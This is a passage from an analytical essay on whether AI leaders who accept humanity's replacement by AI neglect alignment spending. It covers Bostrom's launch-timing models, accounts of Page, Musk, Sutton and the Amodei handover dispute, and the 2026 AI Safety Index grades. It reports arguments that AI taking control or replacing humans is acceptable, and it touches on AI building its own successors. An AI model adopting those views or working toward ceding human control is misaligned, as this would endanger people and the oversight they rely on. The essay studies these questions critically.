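Christiano calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, such an AI must bring about a future at least 90% as good as an aligned one would. He thinks some AIs could meet this standard, but when asked for a figure, he guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment. He added that further thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

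That guess leaves three quarters of the value of the future dependent on alignment. In the race model from the previous section, a team that valued disaster at 25% of success would cut its precautions by at most a quarter, and a team that valued them equally would take none. Most of the disagreement between Barnett and Christiano is therefore about what default AIs would be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a passage in which Christiano says people think of AIs as children when they might as well think of them as companies. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

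Christiano, who finds strict total utilitarianism unappealing, would prefer an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that was probably good. He reasons that nobody can take back control of the universe after giving it away, and that people will later have a better understanding of what makes life valuable. He treats good unaligned successors as a plan B in case alignment proves too hard.

### A successor that has to qualify

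Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and interviews researchers about succession, wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He thinks it must be conscious and must keep expanding its powers and discovering new kinds of value. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) interviewed him about these two traits and about which succession scenarios to avoid.

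Faggella's view can justify more caution than the evolutionary one because an AI could fail to qualify. Anyone who took the first condition seriously would fund research on machine consciousness and hold back a system whose consciousness was in doubt. The delay could be long, since there is no accepted test for consciousness in AI. Judging AIs by how they appear would be a poor substitute for a test, because developers may train them to seem sympathetic, and Christiano fears that people would then be unable to tell which ones deserve sympathy.

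The second condition requires less extra spending, because frontier developers already pay for growing capabilities. Neither condition concerns humans, so a developer who checked only for these two traits would approve an AI that was conscious, endlessly inventive and willing to kill everyone.

### The interests of people alive now

A leader may accept a high risk of extinction without wanting any successor to humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count, not those of future generations or digital minds. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive will die anyway and superintelligence might cure ageing.

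In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

An average does not show how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would then raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement, so the 97% limit shows how much the prospect of a very long life can distort the calculation, not how much risk is acceptable.

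The choice is also rarely between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time, while about 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. Waiting pays as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch. If the starting risk is p₀, research reduces it at a continuous rate r, and yearly mortality is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, the best delay is

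t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3%.

The same formulas show how much research is worth to a leader with these values. Launching at once with a 50% risk gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years with the slower research raises this to about 910, and the faster research raises it to about 1,230. Somebody who cares only about living people therefore has a strong reason to pay for faster alignment research, which also allows an earlier launch.

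They have much less reason to accept a long delay, which in the slower case is worthwhile only if it keeps removing at least about two percentage points of risk a year. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* contrasts this with a commitment to preserving the human species, which could justify postponing a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett thinks delay probably harms living people if the risk of extinction is below one in three. He takes that figure from a model by Jones in which greater wealth keeps adding substantially to wellbeing. If the benefits of wealth level off faster, the same model supports far more caution, unless AI also lengthens lives.

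Bostrom's results are just as sensitive to assumptions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best policy is to launch immediately when the starting risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year. Discounting future years by 3% changes the best policy to a 29-year wait, and also assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good changes it back to an immediate launch. A leader could use reasonable assumptions to defend either launching immediately or waiting.

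One finding that holds up better across Bostrom's scenarios is that the most useful time to pause is just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the actual system. He usually finds that a pause of a few months or years is best, and summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Among ways of pausing, he finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he thinks current leads amount to a few months. In several scenarios the best plan also includes speeding up development before the pause, which an indifferent leader would be happy to do too.

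In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't endorse its stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. A leader who adopted only that part would be ignoring Bostrom's qualifications.

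### Does wanting a good successor pay for alignment?

Successionists accused of neglecting alignment can reply with Alexander's point that creating a worthy heir takes as much alignment work as creating an AI that people could trust. This reply works for a leader who expects AIs to turn out badly by default, and the same reasoning can justify delay. Bostrom cites his own earlier finding that very long delays can be best for the far future if they reduce existential risk. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it, while making a good outcome one percentage point more likely gains a hundredth of it in expectation. A utilitarian with no special concern for humans could therefore support a much longer delay than a humanitarian who wants to save people now dying of old age. Competition from rivals may make such a delay impossible, whether or not the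 leader is indifferent to human survival.

The reply gives no reason to invest in alignment to those who, like Verdon, think any capable AI will be valuable. Barnett is less confident of this, but a leader who took his word "neutral" literally and ignored what research might reveal would see almost as little reason to invest.

It also doesn't cover work that benefits only humans. Suppose a company has built an AI that would fill the galaxy with happy minds, and its safety team wants another year to make sure the AI would spare the people on Earth. A strict utilitarian using Shulman and Bostrom's figures would value humanity's share at about 0.01% of the total. They would support the extra year if it put nothing else at risk, but not if it lowered the chance of a good successor by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A rival with a worse AI could easily pose that much danger. Similarly,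 a utilitarian would want methods for letting humans overrule an AI only while humans remained the better judges.

Skill at alignment could even increase the risk to human survival, because a developer that can choose an AI's values exactly can also make one that is devoted to the wellbeing of digital minds and indifferent to people.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill us for Earth's resources, and thinks even Google co-founder Larry Page would side with humanity. He argues that beings willing to do this are less superior than they think, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. If a successionist agreed that a good successor must not want to take over by force, protecting living people would become part of the alignment work they already had reason to fund, though they would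 still have no reason to prevent a peaceful decline.

The table shows what each view gives a leader reason to do, leaving aside profit, law and fear for their own life. The last row shows a view that rejects succession, for comparison.

| View | Reason to fund alignment | Reason to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary: a more capable mind is a fitting heir | Almost none | None, since delay holds back progress |
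| Total utilitarian who expects default AIs to be poor successors | Very strong for shaping the successor's values and welfare, weak for work that protects only humans | Strong, even for long delays, if they improve the successor |
| Total utilitarian who expects default AIs to be about as good as aligned ones | Weak for instilling human preferences, stronger for finding out what default AIs are like or giving them utilitarian values | Weak, unless the time would settle which future is better |
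| Worthy successor | Strong for testing consciousness and moral worth, weak for human survival unless that is also a condition | Strong until the AI qualifies |
| Interests of people alive now | Strong | Usually months or a few years, longer when the risk is high and research is slowly reducing it |
| Preserving the human species | Strong | Strong, even for small reductions in risk |

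## What AI leaders have said about replacement and what they did about safety

The view that humanity's replacement is acceptable would matter most if held by someone who controls a frontier AI developer, but hardly anyone in that position has expressed it publicly. The best-known example is a private argument that other people have described, and the most explicit statements come from people who don't control a frontier developer's safety budget.

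### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

Larry Page co-founded Google, ran it until 2015 and then ran its parent company, Alphabet, until 2019. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Landymore repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at Musk's birthday party that year.

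Musk gave his own version to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, and Thier (2023) retells it in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*. In this version, Musk and Page argued at a birthday celebration in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans. Tegmark's account gives a different date, so either there were two arguments or one of the dates is wrong. Tegmark is the more useful witness because Musk has a stake in the story. Musk says that OpenAI, which he co-founded, exists because of his late-night talks with Page about AI safety. Thier's article includes no reply from Page.

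Musk's claim that Page was "cavalier" about AI safety bears more directly on alignment spending. He told CNBC that he kept urging Page to be careful and that Page was "really not concerned about the danger of AI". But someone who cared about humanity and expected AI to turn out well would also have been unconcerned. The two men also had a business grievance, and Page stopped seeing Musk after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, to OpenAI with a $1.9 million salary.

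Page had the power the argument requires. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then a small AI company, for $500 million. Musk had tried to talk its co-founder Demis Hassabis out of the sale, telling him that Page should not control the future of AI. The purchase shows that Page wanted advanced AI, but not that he neglected safety. DeepMind's founders included Shane Legg, who was already worried about extinction, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2016 Google researchers, including Dario Amodei, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems in preventing AI accidents.

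Google paid for some safety research while Page was in charge. It's unclear whether he encouraged it, resisted it or never thought about it, and a company of Google's size could employ a few safety researchers without asking him. It's also unclear how much a leader more concerned for humanity would have spent when AI was far less capable.

The clearest effect of Page's remarks was on Musk, who says they led him to start a rival company as a "countervailing force". The industry went from one dominant developer to two. Musk meant this to make AI safer, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams usually increase the danger and enmity between teams always does. Page's opinions may therefore have made AI development riskier without taking anything away from Google's own safety researchers.

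### Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon

Sutton has stated his views publicly. He accepts human extinction only if humans really are holding the universe back, but he calls succession inevitable without any condition. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that people don't treat their children "as machines that must be controlled" but guide and teach them until they grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different.

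A developer who followed this advice would have little use for research on keeping AI obedient, but it might still spend a good deal on guiding and teaching AI, as parents do with their children. Sutton doesn't run a frontier developer, so he has no safety budget to cut. His opinions carry weight among researchers because he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that AI companies now use on their models.

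Verdon doesn't have one either. His company is trying to build the world's most efficient computers and doesn't sell a frontier model. He describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Vox lists some powerful people who have shown sympathy for the movement. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to Verdon.

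These gestures are weak evidence that anyone accepts human extinction. A person can like the movement's enthusiasm for speed and ignore its founder's views on biological life. Tan may have liked the computers, and Andreessen expects AI to make humans rich. Altman's post seems to be banter, and in November 2026 he defended human control of AI.

### Elon Musk's change of tone

Musk has more power over a safety budget than Sutton or Verdon because he controls xAI. His public remarks about replacement have changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for something else. In October 2026, according to Teslo, he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". She concludes that he has accepted the possibility he once wanted to fight. International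 Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also describes him as recasting his old warning, but adds that he still has concerns about safety.

The newer remark could describe a future with or without humans in it. Musk's other comparisons suggest that he expects people to survive without being in charge. He has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) published a Chinese translation of his interview with Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. In it, he compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance and don't bother to rule. He thought that, in engineering terms, humans could not keep control of machines that think so much faster.

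He also told Isaacson that AI might still destroy humanity. He argued that no individual can stop the worldwide race, so he can only watch or take part, and taking part may give him a chance to correct the technology's course. A leader could reason this way whether or not he minded humanity's replacement.

Musk's plan for alignment is to make AI seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He thinks that forcing a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it mad, as happened to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which killed its crew to reconcile two conflicting orders. He also thinks a curious AI would find human civilisation worth preserving because it is unusually valuable to study. But curiosity might not protect people, since people who are curious about animals sometimes dissect them. If Musk is confident in his plan, he may see less need for expensive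 work on monitoring or controlling AI, and so underinvest in it even if he cares a great deal about human survival.

Musk's actions are as hard to interpret as his statements. He helped found OpenAI because he thought Page was careless, and left in 2018 saying that OpenAI wasn't cautious enough, although he also cited a conflict of interest with Tesla. He later built a competitor, xAI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) lists him among the leaders who publicly backed calls for greater caution this year. xAI's safety record is better evidence of his priorities than his metaphors are.

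### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The most recent controversy is about who should make decisions after superintelligence, which is a separate question from whether humans should survive. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and she did not say how many employees held the view. She also described an old product vision slide, revealed in litigation, that summed up the company's idea of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

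Mills listed several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said people would want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around, and in an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. But he has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

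Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He compared it to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. But he said his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because this could save many lives. Axios stood by its report.

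His distinction accounts for most of the earlier remarks. Driving is a life-critical task, and people can let a machine do it without giving up the right to make traffic laws. The economy in which AI distributes resources fits the distinction less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei described it as only one possibility and thought the AI's judgements might be derived from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Williams doubts the denial, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

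Even if the critics are right about Amodei, the quoted remarks do not show him accepting human extinction. Hubinger, his alignment lead, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he meant it as a warning. Teslo describes someone at a large AI lab, possibly Amodei's, who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die". Someone like him accepts handover partly because he fears extinction, and he has strong reason to invest in making the future ruler benevolent.

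Handover could still end in human extinction without anyone wanting it to. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expected industries that serve machines to crowd out those that feed and heal people. He argued that making AI obedient wouldn't prevent this if some of the people giving the orders didn't mind it happening. A leader who favours handover therefore needs to fund more than obedience to keep humans safe afterwards, but that need doesn't show that the leader doesn't care about the additional work.

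#### Rivals who promise human control

Several of Anthropic's competitors disagreed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

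The complaint is fair, and it applies to Anthropic too. Amodei wrote that AI building its own successors may need limits, and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do so fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limits should be. Meanwhile, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that each new Claude speeds up development of the next and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code added in September.

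All these executives also had reason to say what their audiences wanted to hear. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handover would feed a political backlash. Anthropic had gone public the week before Amodei replied, and its shares fell below their offer price on the day of his reply. A chief executive would have had strong reasons that week to deny favouring handover, whether or not he privately favoured it, so Amodei's denial is poor evidence either way.

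#### The "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the expectation of handover extends well beyond Anthropic. In an October lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry has largely accepted that AI will come to run companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think it's inevitable, not because they agree it's good, though he told Axios that some people do think it's good. Ball said he despises this consensus. When he published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

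Believing that AI will inevitably take control affects alignment spending differently from being indifferent to human survival. A leader who believes this would consider research on keeping humans in control wasted, even if they wanted it to succeed, and research on giving AI good values more important. The belief could therefore move money from the first kind of research to the second without changing the total spent on alignment.

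Ball's main evidence against inevitability is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers would have predicted. He argued that anyone told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do would have expected far more unemployment. That is a reason to doubt the believers' timing, but it doesn't show where the displacement will stop. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many of liberalism's basic principles might have to be abandoned.

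### How common the view is

Critch is the source of the only widely quoted figures on how many AI professionals accept extinction. By his count, as reported in an AI Frontiers essay, about 5% believe that AI will be fitter for survival, so humans should "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do". About 10% believe that AI will be morally superior and that the universe would be better if it replaced us entirely. The essay doesn't explain how he arrived at these numbers, though he said he based his 2024 estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

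Critch had hundreds of conversations, which is plenty for an estimate, but he did not pick his colleagues at random. He has worked on extinction risk for over a decade, and people with strong opinions about it may have sought him out. Others may have kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, or said something provocative over a drink that they would never act on. These biases could easily be larger than the margin of error, which would be about 2.5 percentage points either way for a random sample of 300 people, 15 of whom accepted extinction. It's hard to say which way the biases skew the result overall.

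The uncertainty matters because, in Polborn's race model, a single reckless leader can make everyone else less careful. If nine chief executives were drawn at random from AI professionals, the chance that at least one accepted extinction would be about 9% if 1% of the profession did, and 61% if 10% did. Real chief executives aren't random draws, and the ambition that gets someone to the top of an AI company could make them more or less likely than their staff to accept extinction.

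Other observers mostly agree that only a minority accepts extinction. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher speaking for himself, is quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* as saying that the number is small but that these people hold positions "of great influence". The writer Jasmine Sun, whose interview Qureshi summarises, met someone at a conference who, referring to humans, worried "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" in the future. She doesn't think this belief is common in AI labs, but she finds that it makes conversations about safety and policy harder. Teslo also thinks that successionism is uncommon and that support for handover is common. According to Williams, Teslo thinks this support is even more widespread inside AI companies than in the AI safety community.

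#### Two symposiums in 2025

Reporters have observed successionists at two events Faggella organised around his idea of a worthy successor. Wired reported on the first, held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the opening of that report. About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

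The second was an invitation-only meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox's reporter saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US government AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be okay if humans didn't survive. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI companies had trained their models on human writing.

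Going to such a meeting doesn't make someone a successionist. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to the New York event to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed with him. Some guests wanted to merge with machines, which would keep some version of humanity going. The researcher who was content with extinction spoke anonymously, as the organisers required of everyone except the keynote speakers, so nobody can compare his opinion with his work. He may work on alignment himself, or he may have no say in budgets.

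#### What surveys have asked

No survey seems to have measured whether AI researchers would accept humanity's replacement, or how their answers relate to their support for safety work. The best-known surveys of the profession collect probability estimates. The research group AI Impacts has polled the field three times since 2016, and in its latest survey it asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who answers 10% might be horrified by the prospect or quite comfortable with it.

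An anonymous survey could easily ask respondents how good or bad a future would be in which AI had peacefully replaced humans, and how long a delay they would accept to make human survival one percentage point more likely. If successionists accepted less delay than colleagues who saw the same level of risk, that would be the first direct support for step 3 of the argument. There are too few chief executives for a useful sample, but the answers would at least show whether successionist beliefs and attitudes to safety are correlated.

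### Whether the work comes before the belief

A link between successionism and neglect of safety wouldn't prove that the belief caused the neglect. Kulveit's theory is that successionism eases the discomfort of building a dangerous technology, which would mean that people adopt the belief after they start the work. He argues that nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good, and that AI builders are also sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete and want to be on the winning side of history. In his account, ideas that relieve these tensions will spread whether or not they are true.

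Successionism is good at relieving the psychological pressure of building AI that might replace humanity. If humans are cruel and irrational, losing them is less sad. If AIs are our children, building them is parenthood, and if succession is inevitable, the builder isn't to blame. People can assemble this philosophy from older ideas about progress, evolution and the unfairness of favouring one's own species. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among the people closest to building AGI, and to grow as AGI approaches.

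He offers no data for this, and the pattern he predicts could also have other causes. Successionists might be more common inside AI companies because people who already held the view applied for jobs there. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about their views before they joined and again some years later.

Musk's history fits Kulveit's account better than anyone else's described here. In 2014 he feared that humans might be a mere bootloader. He then helped found one AI company and built another, and by 2026 he was describing that role as a possible success. But he may have changed his mind for other reasons. A belief that nobody could stop AI could by itself explain both his decision to join the race and his more cheerful tone. Page's case is less informative, because the quarrel came so close to Google's purchase of DeepMind that the order of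 the two events depends on whose date is right. Even the earlier date wouldn't show what Page believed before Google began working on AI.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay thought it was a brilliant account of how people in the industry come to want humanity replaced. Another objected that someone could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement, whose members also get to be heroes, and that explaining why people find an idea attractive doesn't show that it's wrong. Kulveit agrees that he is not testing whether successionism is true. The objection is a good reason not to use the essay to dismiss successionists, but it doesn't undermine the narrower point about what causes people to hold the belief, since people can adopt a belief for comfort even when it is correct.

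If Kulveit is right, arguing a leader out of successionism might not raise alignment spending. The leader could switch to a more common justification, such as the claim that it's better for the good guys to build AGI first, and go on as before. But even if leaders adopt successionism to justify what they already do, the belief might then help to keep them doing it. Kulveit says it provides "moral cover", which may make it easier for a leader to overrule the safety team the next time.

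### From opinions to budgets

These reports show that some people near the top of the AI industry have accepted, or at least seriously considered, humanity's replacement. It is much harder to connect their opinions to funding or decisions. Page and Musk had the power to act on such views, but Page's are known from other people's recollections and Musk's are ambiguous. Sutton and Verdon have stated their views clearly, but neither controls a frontier developer. The researcher in New York was also clear, but nobody knows what he works on. There is no public record of any of them refusing to fund a safety project, or launching a model early, because human survival didn't matter to them.

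Such decisions would leave little public evidence even if they were common. A leader who cut a project for that reason would probably cite its cost or weak results, and might believe that explanation. Journalists mostly hear what executives say at parties and on podcasts. Anthropic's "god in a box" slide became public only through litigation, which could also reveal budget requests and launch reviews.

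## Safety records of nine AI developers compared with their leaders' views

If indifference to human survival weakened alignment investment, companies with indifferent leaders should have worse safety records than their rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) allows a rough comparison by grading nine developers from the United States, China and Europe. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

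### How the index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They drew on company policies, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance gave the companies letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer graded only domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

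Existential safety is the domain most relevant to the argument about indifferent leaders. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, its monitoring of the AI it uses internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. But it makes up only a sixth of the overall score, the same as current harms, a domain that includes user privacy, watermarks and military contracts. A company could therefore improve its overall score considerably without making extinction any less likely.

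### The scores beside the leaders' opinions

| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | What is known of its leaders' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Dario Amodei rejects handing government to AI, though some critics doubt him |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Sam Altman defends human control |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly favoured digital successors |
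| Meta | 1.32 | F | Alexandr Wang opposes handover |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | Unknown |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Elon Musk calls himself pro-human but expects people to lose control |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Unknown |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Leaders play down the danger |

The ranking does not match how loyal the leaders say they are to humanity. Musk took humanity's side in his quarrel with Page, yet his company gets a failing grade while Google DeepMind ranks third. But Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, so DeepMind's 2026 grade is poor evidence of how he would have treated its safety researchers.

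Anthropic ranks first overall and in five of the six domains. Critics call it the most utilitarian of the big developers, largely because many of its early funders and staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. If the critics are right, Anthropic's ranking is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that anyone willing to see humans replaced neglects alignment. The grades can't be used to test the more careful form, that utilitarians who fear a bad successor neglect only the work that benefits humans alone, because the index doesn't separate that work from the rest of alignment.

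Anthropic's lead is also smaller in existential safety, the category that matters most, where both it and OpenAI received a D+. The institute found no explicit strategy at either company for keeping AGI aligned or under control. One reviewer described Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Mistral, a French developer, scored lowest of the nine. According to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Disbelief in the danger could therefore explain the low score, even if the leaders care about human survival.

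The index offers better support for step 4 of the argument, that leaders have power over budgets and launches. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. A reviewer noted that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. If these companies' leaders were indifferent to human survival, little in the companies' published rules would stop them from acting on that indifference.

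#### How much nine grades can prove

Even a perfect match between views and scores would prove little with so few companies. If one of the nine leaders were known to be indifferent, his company would come last by chance one time in nine. If two were, their companies would take the bottom two places by chance only one time in 36, so that result would be more persuasive. But nobody has established what any of the nine leaders privately thinks about human survival, and the leaders of the three Chinese companies have made no well-known public statements about it.

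The companies also differ in ways that could easily produce the ranking on their own. The three with failing overall grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are the youngest, all founded in 2023. Of the five lowest-ranked companies, only xAI is American, and the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulation they face at home. Size explains less, since Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic and score worse. But an AI developer within a huge company may have to compete for attention with a shopping or social media business, a problem Anthropic doesn't have.

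The scores also depend partly on how much companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and reviewers had to judge the other domains mostly by what companies chose to publish. The institute admits that this makes it hard to distinguish poor safety from poor transparency, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the four companies that didn't answer it hold the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, or not answering may have lowered their grades, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

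The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Its chair is Max Tegmark, the physicist whose recollection is one of the main sources for Page's remarks about digital life. Worried reviewers might mark every company harshly, which would lower all the scores without changing their order. The choice of some indicators could affect the order, though. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether it stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is hard for developers that publish their models for anyone to modify. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises this open approach, which lets customers build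 in whatever safety controls they need.

Comparing each company with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its country and founding date stay the same. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout and Musk controlled xAI, so safety grades can change considerably without a change of leader. Leaders can change their minds about whether human survival matters, but half a year is a short time for such a change.

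### xAI and its former employees

Reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or any continuing engagement with existential safety. In its risk management framework, published in August 2025, xAI sets numerical thresholds for a few dangers and promises to shut a system down fully if necessary. But the framework gives nobody clear authority to order a shutdown and has no procedure linking a breached threshold to launch decisions. The reviewers also found no data on how well xAI's models could do AI research, an ability that could speed up development beyond human control.

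Some evidence may be missing because xAI did not return the survey this time, although it had done so for earlier editions since the first. But accounts by former employees suggest that the company's safety work was also lacking. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one of them told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to this person, Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Half of xAI's founders had left by then. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work.

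These sources are anonymous, and people who have left a company on bad terms may exaggerate its faults. Much of their criticism concerns the content that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produces for users. It had generated sexualised images of children, and Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) mentions a global uproar over people using it to digitally undress others. These are serious failures, but a leader can dislike restrictions on content and still want to prevent extinction. Neglect of product safety would be evidence of indifference to human survival only if the company also neglected existential safety.

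#### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Allegations by Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, bear more directly on extinction. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the lawsuit he filed in California that June against xAI and its owner, SpaceX. Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety made unlawful acts almost certain, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards he asked for and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

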